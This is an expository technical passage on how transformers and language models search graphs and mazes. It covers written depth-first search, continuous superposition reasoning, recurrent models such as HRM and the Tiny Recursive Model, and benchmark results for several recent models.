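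## What changes when a model can write out its steps or repeat its layers?

The taxi model trained on random walks wandered before it reached its destination. Wandering can be a way to search if the model can turn back. The model doesn't have to pick the right branch first, because it can try one, record where it has been, and return if the branch ends. Each node it writes becomes new input, so it can do more sequential steps of computation on a larger graph. For example, Xu and colleagues' language models easily learned star graphs of depth 20 once they could write out the nodes.

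A model can also add sequential steps without writing readable text, by feeding a vector back in as its next input or by running the same layers over the whole input again.

### Searching in writing

In the example with edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 5→6, a depth-first search from 1 to 6 that tries node 2 first writes 2, 4, 2, 1, 3, 5, 6. It goes back a step whenever the current node has no unvisited child.

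Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can choose every move of such a search on any directed graph of a given size. The first layer copies each token's predecessor into that token's position, so the position of an edge's endpoint holds both ends of the edge, and the position of each node in the written record holds that node and the one before it.

The second layer has two heads. The forward head adds a score of c₁ to every child of the current node and subtracts at least as much from every node already in the record, so only unvisited children keep a positive score. The backtracking head adds a smaller score, c₂, to a node each time the search moves from it to the current node, and subtracts c₂ each time the search moves from the current node to it. These scores cancel for any child the search has visited and returned from, so only the node to return to keeps a positive score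 from this head.

| Written so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c₁ for 2 and 3 | – | 2 or 3 |
| 1, 2 | c₁ for 4 | c₂ for 1 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | – | c₂ for 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 2 | – | c₂ for 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 2, 1 | c₁ for 3 | – | 3 |

The goal only determines when the search stops and does not affect any of these scores. A single pass of this network checks which edges leave the current node and which nodes are already in the record. The search takes place entirely in the text, not inside the network.

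With only one layer, the two ends of each edge are still at separate positions when the model has to choose. Ma and Sojoudi show that even finding the only child of a given node then requires a large layer. They measure size as the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the bits per number, which is how much information one attention layer can deliver to one position. On graphs with many edges, one layer needs a size on the order of N² for N nodes, while two layers need only about N log N. For 1,000 nodes, that is a million versus about 10,000, leaving constants aside. Only the width is smaller, since the two-layer network's weight matrices still have about N² entries.

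The earlier proof by Yang and colleagues that one layer is enough for trees seems to contradict this, but their input already puts both ends of an edge into a single vector. That does the work of Ma and Sojoudi's first layer in advance. Their model first writes the path from the goal up to the root and then writes it in the other direction, so for goal 6 it would write 5, 3, 1 and then 3, 5, 6. One head finds the next node, and another keeps track of the direction and switches at the root. For the climb, training has to find a matrix B with

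$$A^{\top} B A = \alpha I$$

where the columns of A are the vectors for the nodes. When α is large, the current node attends almost exclusively to the edge in which it is the child. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches weights of this kind and that the trained model solves trees it has never seen. Since climbing a tree involves no choices, their model needs no record of visited nodes.

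### Exchanging written steps for layers

A deeper network can avoid some of the wrong turns. For k layers, with k at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with a look-ahead of

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

At each node, it checks whether any unvisited child is within L−1 edges of the goal. If so, it moves to that child. Otherwise it continues the ordinary search, trying children in numerical order.

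With three layers, L is 2. At node 1 in the example, neither child is one edge from the goal, so the model tries node 2 first and writes seven nodes in all. With four layers, L is 3. Node 3 is two edges from the goal, so the model goes straight there and writes 3, 5, 6. Six layers give a look-ahead of 9, and eight give 33. The reach doubles with each added layer, as in path merging, but three layers do other work: one pairs the ends of the edges, one collects each node's neighbors, and one picks the move.

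This network searches internally up to a fixed depth, and the rest of the search happens in the text it writes out. However, Ma and Sojoudi specified its weights by hand, and it has no causal mask. It also takes the first child that passes the check, which may not be on the shortest path. If the goal is far away, the check finds nothing for most of the search, so the worst-case guarantee hardly improves.

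In the two-layer version, training can provably find the search procedure. Every training example has the same shape, a short chain leading to a node with several leaves, with the nodes renamed at random. The recorded search visits each leaf and comes back. After enough training on this one shape, the model provably makes valid moves on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In a test with 16 nodes, the model, with enough training, made a valid choice at all 64,325 moments taken from searches of 300 random graphs, many of them with loops. The last cases it got right were nodes with an edge leading back to the node the search had come from.

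Few other results extend to graphs so different in shape from the training graphs. The number of nodes stays fixed, though, because each node has its own dimension in the vectors. Ma and Sojoudi also fixed the first layer and what the two heads write before training, and trained only what the heads attend to. If all the starting values are equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

Even when they wrote out their searches, Kim and He's models struggled on larger graphs, partly because they had trouble finding a node's child in a long list of edges. Ma and Sojoudi use a fixed first layer to prepare that step, while Kim and He's models had to learn everything.

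*Beyond A\** (Lehnert et al., 2024) presented Searchformer, an early model trained to write out a search, using records of the A\* algorithm. A next-token model from the same work solved 70.2 percent of 30×30 mazes correctly. MLM-U did better without training on such records, so learning to imitate a search isn't always the best use of a model's training.

### Keeping every branch in one vector

A written token names one node, so the model commits to one branch at a time. In the Coconut method, the model appends its final vector to the input instead of choosing a token. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model can use such a vector to follow many branches at once. The prompt lists a directed graph, two candidate nodes and a starting node, and the model has to decide which candidate is reachable from the starting node.

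They construct weights for a two-layer transformer with which the vector after c steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

Here V_c is the set of nodes within c edges of the start, and u_v is the vector for node v. The node vectors are orthogonal, so each can still be identified after they are added together. The dot product of t_c and u_v is positive if v is in V_c and zero if it isn't.

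In the five-edge example, the first vector represents node 1 alone. After one step, it is the sum of the vectors for nodes 1, 2 and 3, divided by √3. The second step adds nodes 4 and 5, and the third adds node 6. At each step, the model uses edge markers, where the first layer has gathered both ends of each edge. In the second layer, the fed-back vector attends to every edge that starts at a node already in the vector and adds the node at the other end. The feed-forward part then removes weak stray signals and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

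This is breadth-first search, which visits all nodes one edge away, then all nodes two edges away, and so on. A wrong branch adds no steps, because the vector follows both branches at once. Unlike Kim and He's models, which appeared to merge a separate set for every node, this model keeps a single set and extends it by only one edge per step.

The search ends after at most D steps, where D is the largest distance in the graph. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the best earlier result for written steps, which needed on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes. Ma and Sojoudi's proof has since made the gap much smaller, because a depth-first search writes at most 2(n−1) nodes. It enters each node except the start once and backtracks from it at most once. Continuous steps still have a large advantage on broad, shallow graphs, but very little on a long chain. Both constructions need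 vectors about as long as the number of nodes.

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on problems that take three or four steps. With continuous steps, it was almost always right. It reached only about 75 percent accuracy either with written steps or with none, while guessing would give 50 percent. A 12-layer model with written steps reached 83 percent.

The written steps in this comparison were the nodes of the correct path. A model trained to write only those nodes still has to pick the right branch in a single pass, and it isn't trained to backtrack. The experiment therefore compares continuous steps with a written answer. A model trained to write out a depth-first search would be a fairer comparison.

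The researchers measured how much attention the trained model gave each edge while producing each continuous step. The frontier is the set of nodes that the search has just reached.

| Edges that start at | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A node not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Any node reached so far | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| A frontier node | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
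| A frontier node, along the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The model largely ignores edges that the search can't have reached, as the construction requires. Unlike a plain breadth-first search, which would treat all frontier edges alike, it increasingly favors edges on the correct path. These receive 1.2 times the frontier average at step 1 and almost four times at step 4.

This preference may not come from training on the correct path, since a version that Zhu and colleagues trained on randomly chosen frontier nodes developed a similar pattern. Both candidates come before the start in the prompt, so the model might be combining the outward search with information traced back from the candidates, but nobody has tested this.

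Later studies disagree about how often models learn this kind of search. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) proves that training can produce vectors that combine the nodes of the frontier. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) looked for these vectors in several kinds of models and found signs of them only in models trained from scratch. Language models fine-tuned to use continuous steps either settled on one candidate early or didn't use the combined vectors at all, and solved the task by shortcuts.

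*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) questions the evidence that Coconut performs breadth-first search. It compares Coconut with control models that lack either the fed-back vectors or the staged training, and some of the controls show the same patterns that had suggested this search. The weight on candidate nodes also closely followed the probability of a correct answer, whereas a vector that held several branches would have to keep the wrong ones as well. A more direct test would be to remove a single node from the vector and check whether the model loses track of everything beyond that node.

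### Running the same layers again

Feeding a vector back into a model adds one new position to the input, while a recurrent model updates every position in each round. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes how repeated layers can therefore work through a computation level by level, processing all the nodes on a level in parallel, whereas written steps process one node at a time.

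Mazes were an early test of this idea. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trained recurrent networks on small mazes using six iterations and displayed the output after each iteration. In one example, the network had marked two routes from one end of the maze by the fourth iteration. Its confidence in one of them then rose, and by the seventh iteration its output was fully correct. This looks like a search that follows two branches before dropping one, but the outputs don't show how the network chose between them.

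The 27-million-parameter network that Rodrigues and Kang examined is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, trained on only 1,000 mazes of 30×30 cells. It consists of two four-layer transformers. One updates a fast state and the other a slow state:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_L + z_H)$$

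Here x is the maze, $z_L$ the fast state and $z_H$ the slow one. Each round repeats a set of two fast updates and one slow update twice, for a total of 24 layers. The model runs up to 16 rounds, or 384 layers, then outputs the whole grid with the route marked. Because it doesn't write the route one move at a time, it can't use the shortcut of following the correct earlier moves.

The HRM paper describes the model's results on large mazes as nearly perfect. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that HRM's accuracy on this test, Maze-Hard, is 75 percent, while its own Tiny Recursive Model reaches 85 percent with 7 million parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model uses one two-layer network for both updates. Its training sends the error signal back through a full cycle of updates, whereas HRM's training covers only the last two.

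A Maze-Hard maze can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ shortest paths, according to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), but a model gets credit only for the one in the answer key. These scores therefore partly measure whether the model has learned how the program that made the answer key breaks ties, which has little to do with finding a path.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) shows that measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the answer key chooses between equally short paths. The Tiny Recursive Model's original code had an option to enlarge the training set by rotating and mirroring each maze along with its path. Suppose the answer key always goes right before down when both are equally short. Mirroring the maze along its diagonal turns that path into one that goes down first, which breaks the rule. Training with these inconsistent examples lowered the model's accuracy from 84.6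 to 11.7 percent. Recomputing the path for every rotated or mirrored maze raised it to 94.5 percent. The model that scored 11.7 percent may therefore still have been finding shortest paths that differed from those in the answer key.

*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* avoids the problem by using mazes with a single correct answer. Recursive models with only 9,000 to 128,000 parameters solved an average of 98.9 to 99.9 percent of these mazes, excluding failed training runs. Models this small have little room to memorize maze patterns, which makes a general procedure more likely. Accuracy barely changed with model size and depended more on how many repetitions the training signal passed back through.

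It is less clear what the repetitions contribute once a model has been trained. HRM has most of the route after the first round, where Miyanishi and Morimura also saw the activations change most sharply. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that when HRM solves a maze, it nearly always does so in the earliest rounds. In some failures, the model settled on a wrong route and stayed there. Later rounds evidently don't work like a depth-first search that abandons one branch and tries the next.

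A single round has 24 layers, though, so it could cover 24 cells if each layer extended the route by one cell, and path merging could cover far more. The early solution is therefore compatible with internal search, as long as most of that search happens in the first round.

Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets the slow state as the model's current answer and the fast state as its working memory. Interventions by Rodrigues and Kang partly support this for mazes. Setting the slow state to zero throughout lowered the share of valid routes by 32.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the fast state. But replacing the slow state with one from another maze had little effect until the last round, when it lowered the share by 26 points. Before then, the model could apparently rebuild the slow state from the fast one, which already held much of the route. Neither experiment shows what rule the model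 uses to extend a route or how it rejects a branch.

### Giving mazes to general language models

Language models are much better at solving mazes when they can reason at length before answering. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models from four companies pictures of mazes and asked them for a shortest path, without tools. The main test had 100 mazes, most between 5×5 and 13×13 and some with no solution. The table shows how many each OpenAI model solved.

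| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all eight mazes that had few or no walls, so it could read the pictures. It solved only 2 of 15 mazes with walls in a quarter of the cells. At low reasoning effort, it used about 1,100 tokens for each maze it solved. These models came out in the spring of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

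Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models copy the picture into a grid of text and then try paths in writing until one works. The evidence is good for Anthropic's Claude models, whose reasoning was visible. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the maze row by row, proposed a path, found a wall in the way, and tried another. That is closer to depth-first trial and error than to the breadth-first search in the paper's title. The evidence for the OpenAI models is only indirect, because their reasoning was hidden. More reasoning led to more solved mazes, which would be expected if the models were searching in writing, but also if they were using many other methods.

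The Claude models often copied the maze wrongly. Opus 4.6, for example, read an 8×8 maze as 10×10 and then searched the wrong grid. The models could search well when they received the correct grid as text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score at low effort rose from 2 to 80, and Opus 4.7's rose from 31 to 90.

On ten harder 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 got four right at medium effort. Three of those four had no solution, so it found a path in only one of the seven solvable mazes. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to paths that were too long to work out within the token limit. That fits the two mazes on which the model ran out of tokens. But on three others it gave the correct path length and a wrong path, and the one path it found, at 37 steps, was longer than the solutions to three of the mazes it failed. Keeping track of a large grid seems to have been at least as much of a problem as running out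 of tokens.

A readable search reveals little about what happens within each pass. When a model writes the next cell of a path, its layers may have checked only that the cell is open, as in Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network, or they may have looked several cells ahead, as in the deeper version. Either model would write out its attempts and backtrack from dead ends, but the one that looks ahead would reach fewer of them. Counting how often a model avoids wrong branches of different lengths, and comparing that with a program that picks open cells at random, could help show how far ahead the model looks.

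The answer also may not depend on the search a model writes out. Researchers could test this by changing one cell in the grid a model has written and checking whether its path changes to match. Rodríguez Salgado ran a weaker test, instructing models not to write a grid or search step by step. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a grid anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this instruction and 19 without it, but its reasoning was hidden, so there is no way to tell whether it complied.

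*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested four models from 2025. One of them, Gemini-2.5-Flash, did much better with lists of connections than with drawn mazes, but only when it reasoned before answering. On 5×5 mazes in list form, telling the models to reason first raised Gemini's score from 8 to 86 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0 to 78 percent and DeepSeek-Chat's from 14 to 74 percent, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at about 30 percent. Gemini's score fell to 42 percent on 9×9 mazes.

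On drawn 5×5 mazes, reasoning didn't help Gemini, and all four models solved between 26 and 34 percent when they reasoned first. The paper takes the gap between the formats as a sign that the models lack a robust map. However, such similar low scores from four quite different models may point to a problem with the drawings or the scoring. Sonnet and Opus did far better on Rodríguez Salgado's character grids, many of which were larger. The 5×5 mazes also contained loops, and the scoring accepted only one path, so some answers marked wrong may have been valid.

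Even if the models really do fail when given drawings, they could be failing to read the drawings, which wouldn't rule out an internal map. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence comes only from the models' behavior.

The same paper gives clearer evidence about unfamiliar sizes from an experiment that fine-tuned T5, an older language model from Google, on 8,000 mazes of one size and tested it on others. After training on 5×5 mazes, it solved 81 percent of new 5×5 mazes, 41 percent of 6×6 mazes and only 9 percent of 9×9 mazes. Smaller mazes were much easier for it, and after training on 9×9 mazes it solved 54 percent at that size and 78 percent at 5×5. A model that had learned to follow connections over any distance should not lose about half its accuracy when the grid grows by one row and one column, although unfamiliar cell names may account for part of the loss.

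*Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) tried to locate the errors more precisely, using three older models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The 1,050 mazes had no loops and ranged from 3×3 to 30×30. All three models failed almost every maze from 10×10 on, even though they reasoned in writing. The first mistake was a wrong choice at a fork in 59 percent of failures, a misreading of nearby walls in 39 percent, and losing the general direction of the goal in only 1 percent. A simple shortcut would give a model that general direction, but following it at a fork can lead into a dead end.

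The researchers then let a program walk along the corridors and consulted the model only at forks. In one version, the program also walked back from dead ends and kept a list of the branches that had failed. GPT-4o's success rate rose by up to 92 percentage points on mid-sized mazes. The program now did most of the depth-first search, so the gain may not mean that the model chose well at forks. A maze without loops has a limited number of wrong branches, and a program that backs out of each one will eventually reach the goal even if the choices are random, provided it has enough attempts. Success still fell sharply at 30×30, where the model had many more forks to decide and a much longer list of failed branches to read.
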